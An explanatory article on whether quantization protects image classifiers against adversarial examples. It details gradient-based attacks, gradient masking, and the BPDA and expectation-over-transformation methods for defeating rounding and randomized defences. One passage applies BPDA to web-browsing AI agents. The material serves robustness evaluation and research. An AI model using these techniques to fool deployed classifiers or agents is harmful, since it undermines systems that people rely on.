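# Low-precision quantization as a defense against adversarial examples, and the problem of gradient masking

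## Adversarial examples and low-precision networks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Quantization replaces each number in a model with the nearest of a small set of allowed values, which saves memory and lets the model run on cheaper hardware. Since 2017, researchers have asked whether this coarseness also makes a network harder to fool. They have reached different conclusions, partly because resistance to attack is difficult to measure in any network, and rounding makes it more difficult.

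### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to any one pixel value in an image. For a color photograph whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, a common choice is 8. A value of 120 may then end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range, which people hardly notice. In papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, the same budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. This budget limits the L∞ distance, which is the largest single difference between the original and altered values. Some attacks instead measure change by Euclidean distance (L2) or by the number of altered pixels (L0).

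Even this small budget permits an enormous number of images. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, with three color values per pixel. That makes 3,072 values per image, most of them with 17 permitted settings. An attacker can't try every combination, so they need some way to search.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple reason why such small changes can have large effects. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, the effect therefore grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.05 and ε = 0.031, the sum moves by almost 5. Random noise of the same size moves the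 sum far less because its effects mostly cancel.

Their best-known example is a picture of a panda. The attack changed each pixel value by no more than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, and the network's classification changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reprints the example when introducing the attacks described below.

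### Three attacks that use gradients

The picture came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, then yields the gradient, which records for each pixel whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss. The attacker keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by the whole budget at once:

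x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

With a budget of 8, the attacker raises or lowers each pixel value by 8 and clips the result to the range 0 to 255. A pixel doesn't change if its gradient is exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero. This hardly matters for an ordinary network, but rounding can make the gradient zero everywhere.

FGSM takes one large step on the assumption that the loss is close to linear throughout the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point inside the budget and repeat

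xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any pixel that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 and steps of size 2. Seven such steps could carry a pixel 14 units away, so the projection is doing real work. The same procedure without the random start goes by the name of basic iterative method (BIM).

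Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem around and looked for the smallest change r that makes the network output a chosen wrong class t. Their attack minimizes

‖r‖² + c · f(x + r), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The Z values are the logits, the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. The function f falls to zero or below once the target class has the highest score. Setting κ above zero requires the target class to lead by a wider margin, which helps when the attacker wants to reuse the image on another network. The constant c sets the trade-off between the attack's success and the size of the change, and the attack finds a good value by binary search. To keep pixels in their legal range, the attacker writes the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and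 optimizes over w.

The attack produces an image with fractional pixel values, which Carlini and Wagner round to whole numbers. Rounding sometimes weakens the attack slightly, so they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. This search never failed in their experiments. Against one large image classifier, the attack succeeded while altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

This attack has no fixed perturbation budget, so low accuracy under it means little without knowing how much the attack changed the images. Many papers use only its loss function and optimize it with PGD, which has a fixed budget.

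### What the attacker knows

A claim of robustness needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The budget sets the capability. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the architecture, the weights and every detail of the defense, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be full probabilities or just the winning label.

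Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker has full knowledge of the defense, since a defense that depends on a secret design fails when the design leaks. They also recommend testing with adaptive attacks, which use that knowledge to target the specific defense. Standard attacks with default settings are not enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defenses.

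A transfer attack needs less access to the target model. The attacker crafts adversarial examples on one model and uses them on another, relying on the fact that different networks tend to make the same mistakes. Low-precision networks are natural targets for this attack. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) describes an attacker who attacks a well-known full-precision network and then shows the resulting images to a device that runs a quantized version.

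### Quantization

Low-precision networks need less memory and computation. According to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (Krishnamoorthi, 2018) reports speedups of two to three times on ordinary processors and up to ten times on specialized ones. Language models have increased the need for these savings. A model with 7 billion weights needs 28 gigabytes at 32 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits, and *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 8-bit and 4-bit integers as the typical formats for running such models on personal and edge devices. The one-bit and two-bit networks in much of the robustness literature have much lower precision than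 these formats.

The usual scheme is uniform quantization, in which the allowed values are evenly spaced. With b bits there are 2ᵇ of them. Three bits on the range 0 to 6 give eight values and seven gaps, so

Δ = 6 / (2³ − 1) ≈ 0.857 and Q(x) = Δ · round( clamp(x, 0, 6) / Δ )

where clamp moves anything below 0 up to 0 and anything above 6 down to 6. The allowed values are 0, 0.857, 1.714, 2.571, 3.429, 4.286, 5.143 and 6, and the gap Δ between neighbors is the quantization step. An input of 2.0 becomes 1.714. Rounding shifts a number inside the range by at most half a step, here 0.43, while clamping can shift an outlier by much more: 7.5 becomes 6. A wider range reduces the clamping error and increases the rounding error. Practical versions add an integer offset, the zero-point, so that zero itself suffers no error.

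The range 0 to 6 is realistic because it is the output range of ReLU6, an activation function that clips values below 0 and above 6. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) uses ReLU6 in its quantized networks.

Quantization can apply to a network's input, weights or activations. Quantizing the input reduces the color depth of the image before the network sees it, for example from 256 shades to 8. Quantizing the weights rounds the numbers the network learned. Quantizing the activations rounds the intermediate signals each layer passes to the next. In the extreme case, a binarized network limits its weights, and often its activations, to two values, usually -1 and +1. A ternary network uses weights of -1, 0 and +1.

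Rounding the weights affects an attacker very differently from rounding the inputs or activations. Weights are rounded once, before the network receives any image, and the network remains an ordinary function of its input with ordinary gradients. Inputs and activations are rounded anew for each image, as part of the computation from the pixels to the loss. A result about "quantized networks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenters rounded.

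Post-training quantization converts a finished network with little or no extra data, and Nagel and colleagues find it usually sufficient at 8 bits. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the network learns, which gives better accuracy at lower precision but requires retraining. According to *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021), this retraining can take several hundred passes through the data.

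### The derivative of a staircase

The graph of Q is a staircase. Moving the input from 2.00 to 2.01 leaves the output at 1.714, so the derivative there is zero. At 2.143, halfway between two allowed values, the output jumps to 2.571 and has no derivative. These jump points are isolated, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along the path from the loss back to the values it is adjusting, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. A network with rounding in that path therefore cannot learn if backpropagation uses the exact derivative of Q.

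The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator: round in the forward pass, and treat the rounding as the identity when computing gradients. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. In code it is a single line, which Lin and colleagues write as

y = x + stop_gradient[ Q(x) − x ]

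The two x terms cancel in the forward pass and leave Q(x). In the backward pass the program treats the bracket as a constant, so the derivative is 1. Krishnamoorthi's version passes the gradient through where the input lies inside the quantizer's range and sets it to zero where the input was clamped.

During training, the program also keeps a full-precision copy of every weight. If the allowed weights are 0.1 apart and each update is 0.001, rounding after every update would undo it. The copy accumulates the updates, so after about fifty in the same direction, the rounded weight moves to its next value.

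The estimator supplies a direction for a function that has no useful gradient, and the 2013 paper calls it clearly biased. Its sign is correct for a single layer of neurons but is not guaranteed to be correct through several. Training works despite this. An attacker can also compute straight-through gradients with respect to the pixels, but these may also point the wrong way. If the attacker instead uses the literal derivative of the quantized activations, the gradients are zero and FGSM returns the original image.

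### Adversarial accuracy is an upper bound

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack. True robustness within a budget is the share of inputs for which no permitted change causes an error. An attack tries only a few of the permitted images (FGSM tries one), so adversarial accuracy can only equal or exceed true robustness. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check. But an attack may fail because the model is strong or because the attack is weak, and adversarial accuracy alone is not enough to determine which.

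Mądry and colleagues' own results show how much the choice of attack matters. They trained one CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD and then tested it in several ways, always with a budget of 8:

| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
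| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The same design, trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

An evaluator who had run only the last of these tests would have called the network almost immune. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later attacked Mądry's network with four methods together and got 44.04%. That is not much lower than the original estimate, which was therefore fair in this case.

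Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers and found lower accuracy than reported in all but one. The gap was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. One network had 89.48% accuracy under their improved version of PGD with the usual loss, but 0.00% when they changed the loss and aimed at particular wrong classes. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) counts 13 defenses whose robustness was overstated even though they appeared after the evaluation guidelines were published.

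Combining attacks tightens the bound if the evaluator combines them image by image. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on half the test images, but on different halves. A table of separate results shows 50% accuracy twice, although one attack or the other succeeds on every image. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, therefore recommends taking the worst outcome for each image before averaging. The result is still only a bound. Certainty requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists, which is much harder to obtain.

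### Three competing claims

Some researchers hold that quantization protects networks against adversarial examples. The intuition is that rounding should absorb a small perturbation. Galloway and colleagues made this claim in 2017 about networks with binarized weights and activations.

Lin and colleagues argue that ordinary quantization makes networks less robust to adversarial examples. When they quantized the activations of a CIFAR-10 network to 5 bits, its accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 94.8% to 94.7%, but its accuracy under FGSM fell from 39.3% to 30.2%. However, both FGSM figures are upper bounds from a weak attack. A stronger attack usually reduces an undefended full-precision network's accuracy to almost zero, so the gap may reflect how easily a single-step attack succeeds more than how many adversarial examples exist.

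Bernhard and colleagues conclude that quantization offers no reliable protection and that rounding the activations mainly hides the gradient. This is called gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist near the input but the model's gradients do not help an attacker find them. Their fully binarized CIFAR-10 network kept 66% accuracy under FGSM, against 12% for the full-precision version. An attack with the same budget that used only the networks' outputs reduced the binarized network to 16% and the full-precision one to zero. The binarized network's advantage therefore shrank from 54 points to 16, and a better attack might remove the rest, since 16% is only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

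## Whether rounding removes a small perturbation

The argument that quantization protects a network is that an attacker can change each pixel only slightly, and rounding sends nearby values to the same allowed value. If the change is smaller than the quantization step, the clean and altered pixels should therefore round to the same number, and the rest of the network should receive the same input as it would without the attack.

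Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than 1/255 of the range, because an 8-bit image discards them. *Feature Distillation* (2018), which proposes a defense based on JPEG compression, gives nearly the condition above. It states that a quantization step larger than the perturbation ideally eliminates it, but that rounding errors can interfere.

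Rounding divides the range into intervals, with a threshold halfway between each pair of neighboring allowed values. Two values round to the same number only if they lie in the same interval, however close together they are. For example, cutting an 8-bit image to 3 bits leaves eight allowed values, 255/7 ≈ 36.4 apart, with thresholds at about 18.2, 54.6, 91.1 and so on. A pixel of 54 becomes 36.4 and a pixel of 55 becomes 72.9, so a change of 1 before rounding becomes a change of about 36.4 after it. Rounding removes a perturbation only if it doesn't move the clean value across a threshold, which depends on both the size of the perturbation and how close the clean value is to a threshold.

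### Values that start on the grid

Rounding protects best when the clean value is already one of the allowed values. The nearest threshold is then half a step away, so rounding removes any smaller change, though a change of 0.6 of a step would still round to the neighboring value. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) uses this guarantee for classifiers whose inputs are all 0 or 1. With rounding, accuracy under FGSM equaled clean accuracy for budgets below 0.5 but dropped sharply at 0.5, where an altered 0 can round to 1.

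Ordinary image files also start on a grid, because their pixel values are whole numbers. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) analyzes what happens when an attacker adds a random perturbation to such an image and rounds the result to 8 bits again. For an image with 268,203 pixel values, rounding removes nearly all of a perturbation whose Euclidean length is below 0.1, or a typical change of about a twentieth of a quantization step per value. Rounding makes large perturbations larger, raising the expected squared length from ρ² to about ρ² + nΔ²/12, where ρ is the original length, n the number of values and Δ the quantization step.

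This rounding barely hinders an attacker who plans for it. The same paper tested an attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the attack rounded only at the end, it needed an average Euclidean change of 1.43. Rounding after every step let later steps make up for changes lost to rounding and lowered the figure to 0.32. Adjusting the length of each step in advance lowered it to 0.28. All three versions succeeded 100% of the time.

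### Values spread between thresholds

A photograph cut to 3 bits is a harder case for the defender, because most of its pixel values lie somewhere between the allowed ones. Suppose that a clean value is equally likely to be anywhere between two neighboring thresholds, and that the attacker raises it by d, with d smaller than Δ. The value crosses the upper threshold if it started within d of it, which has probability d/Δ. The rounded value then jumps by a full step. Otherwise it doesn't change. This gives

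mean change = (d/Δ) · Δ = d

mean squared change = (d/Δ) · Δ² = dΔ

So on average, rounding preserves the total size of the perturbation but concentrates it in fewer pixels. *Small Width, Low Distortions* (2015), a mathematical paper on quantized measurements, proves that rounding preserves the distance between any two numbers on average, provided that the same uniform random offset is added to both before rounding.

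With a shift of 8 and a step of 36.4, about 22% of the pixels move, each by 36.4. The mean change is still 8, but the root-mean-square change rises from 8 to √(8 × 36.4) ≈ 17. Counting whole-number pixel values gives the same share, since 56 of the 256 possible values cross a threshold when the attacker adds 8. If the attacker chooses the direction for each pixel, values just above a threshold can cross it too, which raises the count to 112 of 256, or about 44%.

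The rise from 8 to 17 makes the attack look more damaging than it is. Before rounding, the attacker could move the weighted sum from the previous section by almost 5. With 3-bit rounding, about 675 of its 3,072 inputs still move in the direction the attacker wants, each by 1/7 instead of 0.031. With the same average weight size of 0.05, the sum moves by 675 × 0.143 × 0.05 ≈ 4.8. Which inputs cross a threshold depends on where they started, but if they start independently, this typically changes the result by only about 0.16. The extra squared distance comes from this random variation in which inputs cross, and its effects mostly cancel in a sum. Choosing directions freely doesn't help the attacker here, because half of the 44% can only cross a threshold in the unhelpful direction. For a linear classifier with evenly spread inputs, the attack is about as strong after rounding as before.

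If values are spread evenly between rounding thresholds, rounding enlarges the root-mean-square change by a factor of √(Δ/d), which is greatest for the smallest perturbations. Lin and colleagues measured the opposite pattern inside networks, where quantization reduced small perturbations and magnified large ones. This suggests that many of those signals started well away from a threshold.

### Black-and-white digits

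MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, comes close to the defender's best case because most pixels are either background or ink. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that in an average image over 80% of pixel values are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If pixels are rounded at a single threshold of 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can therefore flip at most about 6% of them, compared with 60% if the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

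Tramèr and colleagues rounded the inputs of an ordinary network in this way. Its error under BIM with a budget of 0.3 was at most 11.4%, similar to that of Mądry's network, which had needed computationally intensive training on adversarial examples. Such training seems to produce a similar kind of rounding inside the network. Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST networks and found that they had learned filters that discard pixel values below a threshold. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, conclude that Mądry's defense performs little better on these digits than simple binarization.

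Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, give a theoretical version of the MNIST result. If every input value is -1 or +1, thresholding undoes any change smaller than 1, and in their model, a single example is then enough to learn a robust classifier. They also built thresholds into the first layer of real networks. These networks needed far fewer training images to become robust on MNIST, but the thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

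*Exploring the role of Input and Output Layers* (2020) defends binarization at 128 by arguing that a slight change affects only pixels close to 128. This is true of any image. If pixel values are evenly spread, a perturbation of up to 8 can flip only those at 16 of the 256 possible values. But each flip turns black into white or white into black, so adding 8 to every pixel still changes the binarized image by about 8 per pixel on average. On photographs, binarization also destroys much of the information the network needs to recognize the object.

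Even on MNIST, the protection covers only small changes to individual pixels. Tramèr and colleagues rotated each digit by 20°, which left accuracy above 95% without an attack. When they ran the attack on the rotated digits, accuracy fell to 65%, both for the network with rounding and for Mądry's. When they also flipped five random pixels, accuracy fell below 50% for both.

Rounding can also erase differences that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows two images that people read as different digits but that become identical after thresholding at 0.5. No network that receives only the rounded image can classify both correctly.

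### A fixed list of colors

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied whether the MNIST result extends to color photographs. Their first version, *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Data-Specific Discretization*, was optimistic. Their revised version, *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, concludes that the method is unlikely to help except on the simplest datasets if the underlying network is fragile.

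One defense replaces each pixel with the nearest color from a fixed list, the codebook. The colors must be far enough apart that the attacker can't push a pixel from one to another, but still represent the images well enough for accurate classification. To build the codebook, an algorithm picks the most common color in the training images, deletes all pixels within a chosen distance of it, and repeats.

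Chen and colleagues prove that rounding each pixel to the nearest color in a codebook removes small perturbations for an idealized kind of data. Every image starts with a few true colors, all equally common and at least Γ apart, and noise then shifts each pixel by at most Γ/8. The algorithm that builds the codebook recovers each true color to within an error ν. If Γ is more than 16ν and the attacker may shift each pixel by up to 5ν, the noise shifts a pixel by at most 2/16 of Γ, the attack shifts it by less than 5/16, and the codebook error adds less than 1/16. The total is less than half of Γ, so rounding still sends the pixel to the right codebook entry. The network then only has to withstand color errors of up to ν instead of attacks of size 5ν.

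These conditions are demanding. With plenty of training data, ν is about σ√(ln k), where σ is the width of the noise and k is the number of colors. The colors must therefore be more than 13σ apart when there are two of them, and more than 38σ apart when there are 300.

The attack used to test the defense applies the real rounding in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass. The table gives some of the results for networks trained without rounded images. Perturbation budgets are on a 0 to 1 scale for MNIST and a 0 to 255 scale for CIFAR-10.

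| Images | Network's training | Budget | Colors in codebook | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.3 | No rounding | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.3 | 2 | 98.81% | 75.3% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.3 | No rounding | 98.40% | 92.62% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.3 | 2 | 98.17% | 97.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 2 | No rounding | 96.2% | 3.0% |
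| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 91.3% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 67.7% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 2 | 2 | 24.2% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 8 | No rounding | 87.3% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 8 | 300 | 87.3% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 8 | 50 | 84.3% | 39.5% |

On MNIST, reducing images to two colors raises an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from zero to 75.3%. That is lower than the 88.6% accuracy implied by Tramèr's 11.4% error, perhaps because the attack was stronger or the network different. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network gains at most 1.3 percentage points, or 13 of the 1,000 test images. Smaller codebooks made that network less robust.

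Retraining on rounded images helped ordinary CIFAR-10 networks more. With two colors, adversarial accuracy rose to 46.7%, but clean accuracy was only 68.5%. Mądry's network reaches about the same adversarial accuracy against a perturbation budget four times as large, with much better clean accuracy. On ImageNet, using 300 colors raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 4.9% to 14.1% under a ten-step attack with a budget of 4. This is the most favorable result on photographs, although a ten-step attack is not a severe test.

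For MNIST, Chen and colleagues also computed a lower bound on true robustness. For each pixel, they listed the codebook colors that a permitted change could reach, then ran the network on every combination. At a budget of 0.1, this proved 96.43% of the test images safe, against 94.18% for the best earlier method. At 0.3, it proved only 4.31% safe, because almost all the other images had more than 2²⁵ combinations, too many to check. True robustness at that budget could therefore be anywhere between 4.31% and 97.24%.

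### Why photographs are harder

The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million distinct colors. Chen and colleagues plotted samples of these colors and found no separate clusters. The colors are densest along the line of grays. The algorithm picks its codebook from these grays, which represent the other colors poorly.

They also counted how many different rounded images an attacker could produce from one original. In the median MNIST image, only 47 of the 784 pixels could change color, which gives 2⁴⁷ possibilities. For CIFAR-10 with 300 colors, the median was about 300²⁷⁶.

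Chen and colleagues argue that at least one of these many images very likely gets the wrong label, because an ordinary network changes its answer within tiny distances. The large count alone does not prove this. They illustrate the dilemma with one-pixel images, where the pixel's range is divided into many short intervals that alternate between two classes. A codebook with far fewer entries than intervals loses accuracy because each entry covers both classes. If it has about as many entries as intervals, the entries are so close together that an attacker can move the pixel from one to the next. They apply the same reasoning to thermometer encoding, which also rounds each pixel but represents the result as a string of bits.

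This informal argument depends on the network being fragile to begin with. But adversarial training on rounded images did not solve the problem either. CIFAR-10 networks retrained on images rounded to 50 or 300 colors resisted attacks on more than 98% of their training images but on fewer than half of the test images.

### Moving the thresholds

A fixed codebook has to suit every image. Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020), in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, choose a new codebook for each image, since a stop sign may be mostly red and white even if the dataset has no clear color clusters. They prove a guarantee for images with exactly two gray levels at least w apart. The defense puts its threshold midway between the darkest and the lightest pixel. An attacker with budget ε can move that threshold by up to ε and a pixel toward it by another ε, so the two levels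 stay separate if 2ε < w/2, or ε < w/4. With a fixed codebook, some of these images have a gray level right next to a threshold, and a change of 1 can make pixels of that level round to different values.

On CIFAR-10, adapting the codebook didn't help against an attack with a per-pixel budget. An adversarially trained network had 51.72% adversarial accuracy without rounding, 52.91% with a fixed codebook and 50.14% with an adaptive one. On higher-resolution remote-sensing images, the adaptive codebook raised accuracy from 43.89% to 45.24%, and blurring the images before rounding raised it to 53.33%, so most of the gain came with the blurring. Feng and colleagues also retrained the networks that used adaptive codebooks but not those that used fixed ones, so the comparison between the two is not quite fair.

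Other defenses add random noise before rounding, so that the attacker can't predict which pixels will cross a threshold. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) does this to soften what it calls bin edge effects. If the noise is uniform and one step wide, every pixel has the same probability d/Δ of crossing, whatever its original value. But the average rounded value equals the value before noise and rounding, as *Quantized Compressive Sensing with RIP Matrices* (2018) proves for rounding down, so the perturbation remains in the average. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, use Gaussian noise instead. They show that noise followed by rounding makes the clean and altered images statistically harder to tell apart, and derive a lower bound on accuracy that holds for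 any classifier.

Without noise, rounding is certain to remove a perturbation only at pixels farther from a threshold than the perturbation budget, and a defender can count those pixels before running any attack. For the remaining pixels, the calculation gives the size of the jumps but not the network's response to them, which depends on its weights and on whether it was trained on rounded images. The calculation also covers only a single rounding of the input, while a network with quantized activations rounds again at every layer. Measuring the response requires an attack that can find the pixels near a threshold, and the zero gradient of a rounded input doesn't show where they are.

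## Gradient masking and the tests that reveal it

Rounding can leave a network with a gradient of zero even though adversarial examples still exist close to the input. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. One of its examples is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image and so has no useful gradient. An attacker can get around this by crafting adversarial examples on a smooth model that behaves similarly.

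A single pixel can show the difference between gradient masking and real robustness. With the 3-bit rounding of the previous section, pixel values of 45 and 50 both become 36.4, and the derivative is zero at both. The next threshold is 54.6. An attacker with a budget of 8 can raise 45 only to 53, which still rounds to 36.4, so the rounding protects this pixel. The attacker can raise 50 to 58, which rounds to 72.9, so there the zero derivative only hides a change the attacker can make.

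Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.4. FGSM succeeded on 43.29% of images when it used the network's own gradients, and on 71.25% when the images were crafted on a substitute network trained to imitate the first one's answers. The network's own gradients were therefore less useful for the attack than the substitute's. After training with a budget of 0.3, the order reversed, with the direct attack succeeding on 29.56% of images and the substitute attack on 10.30%. The second network was less masked, though a single-step attack can't show how robust it was.

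Even very fine rounding is enough to cause masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) considers an undefended network with a 255-step staircase function added in front. The staircase only reduces the input to 8 bits, so the network stays about as easy to fool. But CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from gradients at random points, would rate the network as highly robust because all the sampled gradients would be zero. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp makes the function continuous but doesn't solve the problem. If the ramps take up a fifth of each step, the derivative is still zero at 80% of random points.

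### Three types of obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from how a defense is built, as opposed to masking that a network learns in training, for example when its gradients come to point the wrong way. They distinguish shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients, and quantization can cause all three.

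Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, either because an operation has no useful derivative or because the computer's arithmetic is unstable. Rounding the inputs or activations is the most obvious example. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a less obvious one in a defense that applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs. This operation changes nothing mathematically, but it made the gradients numerically unstable, and the defense failed once they removed it.

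Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Some quantizers round up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on the distance to each neighboring grid value. On the grid from 0 to 6 in the first section, 2.0 lies a third of the way from 1.714 to 2.571, so it rounds up a third of the time. An attacker who computes a gradient for one random outcome may get a different outcome when they submit the image.

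Vanishing and exploding gradients typically arise when a defense runs a network many times on its own output. Backpropagation then multiplies so many derivatives that the product becomes tiny or enormous. The gradient can also vanish at the output if the network is extremely confident. With two classes, the derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class. If the correct class's score exceeds the other by more than about 17, p rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and this derivative becomes zero. The derivative with respect to the wrong class's score is about e⁻ᵈ, where d is the difference between the scores. It rounds to zero when d reaches about 104, which makes the whole gradient exactly zero.

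Binarized networks can easily reach such leads, because a class score that adds up 1,024 products of -1 and +1 can range from -1,024 to 1,024 unless the network scales it down afterward. Ordinary networks can saturate too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that in one of its networks for detecting marks on ballots, all 1,000 test images had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step of PGD. Croce and Hein show that dividing all the scores by a constant can restore a vanished gradient without changing any classification. Temperature-scaled attacks on binarized networks use the same idea.

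### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Athalye and colleagues attack shattered gradients with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which works as follows:

1. Choose a differentiable function g whose output is close to that of the layer that blocks the gradient. For rounding, g can be the identity.
2. Run the image through the real network, including the real rounding, and compute the loss.
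3. Backpropagate, but use the derivative of g for the blocking layer.
4. Take a PGD step, project the image back into the budget, and return to step 2.

If g is the identity, this is the straight-through estimator applied to pixels instead of weights. For a classifier f behind a quantizer Q, the attacker computes the gradient of f at the rounded image Q(x) and uses it to change the unrounded image x.

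Suppose this gradient indicates that raising the pixel from 50 would increase the loss. With steps of size 2, the pixel moves to 52 and then 54, while its rounded value stays at 36.4. The third step takes it to 56, and the rounded value jumps to 72.9. The attacker doesn't need to know where the threshold is, because small updates accumulate in the unrounded pixel, just as they accumulate in the full-precision copy of a weight during training.

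The gradient describes a small change at 36.4, but the actual change is a jump of 36.4, so some steps will be wrong. Athalye and colleagues report that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack for this reason. They also found that using g in the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless, because the attacker is then optimizing against a different network from the one they want to fool.

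A poor choice of g can also make the attack fail. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) tests seven substitute derivatives on spiking networks, whose neurons send all-or-nothing signals much like binarized activations. Attacks using the best derivative succeeded far more often than those using the worst, and which derivative was worst varied between experiments. A single failed BPDA attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

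BPDA remains effective against newer systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies AI agents that read web pages and compress the images with JPEG, which rounds each image's frequency components. On 60 shopping pages, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA to account for it. The second figure uses the worst result from several attacks on each page, so a small part of the drop may come from the extra attempts.

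### Expectation over Transformation

Against a random defense, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over its random choices. If t is a random transformation of the image, then

∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

In Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker draws k random versions t₁ to tₖ at each step of PGD, computes a gradient for each, and moves the image in the direction of the average gradient.

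Athalye and colleagues attacked a defense that randomly switches off activations, averaging the gradient over only ten random draws at each step. The defense's accuracy fell to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Its inventors had tested it only against single-step gradient attacks. Another defense randomly resized and padded each image, and its inventors had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even when an image counted as an error only if the network misclassified it in all ten trials.

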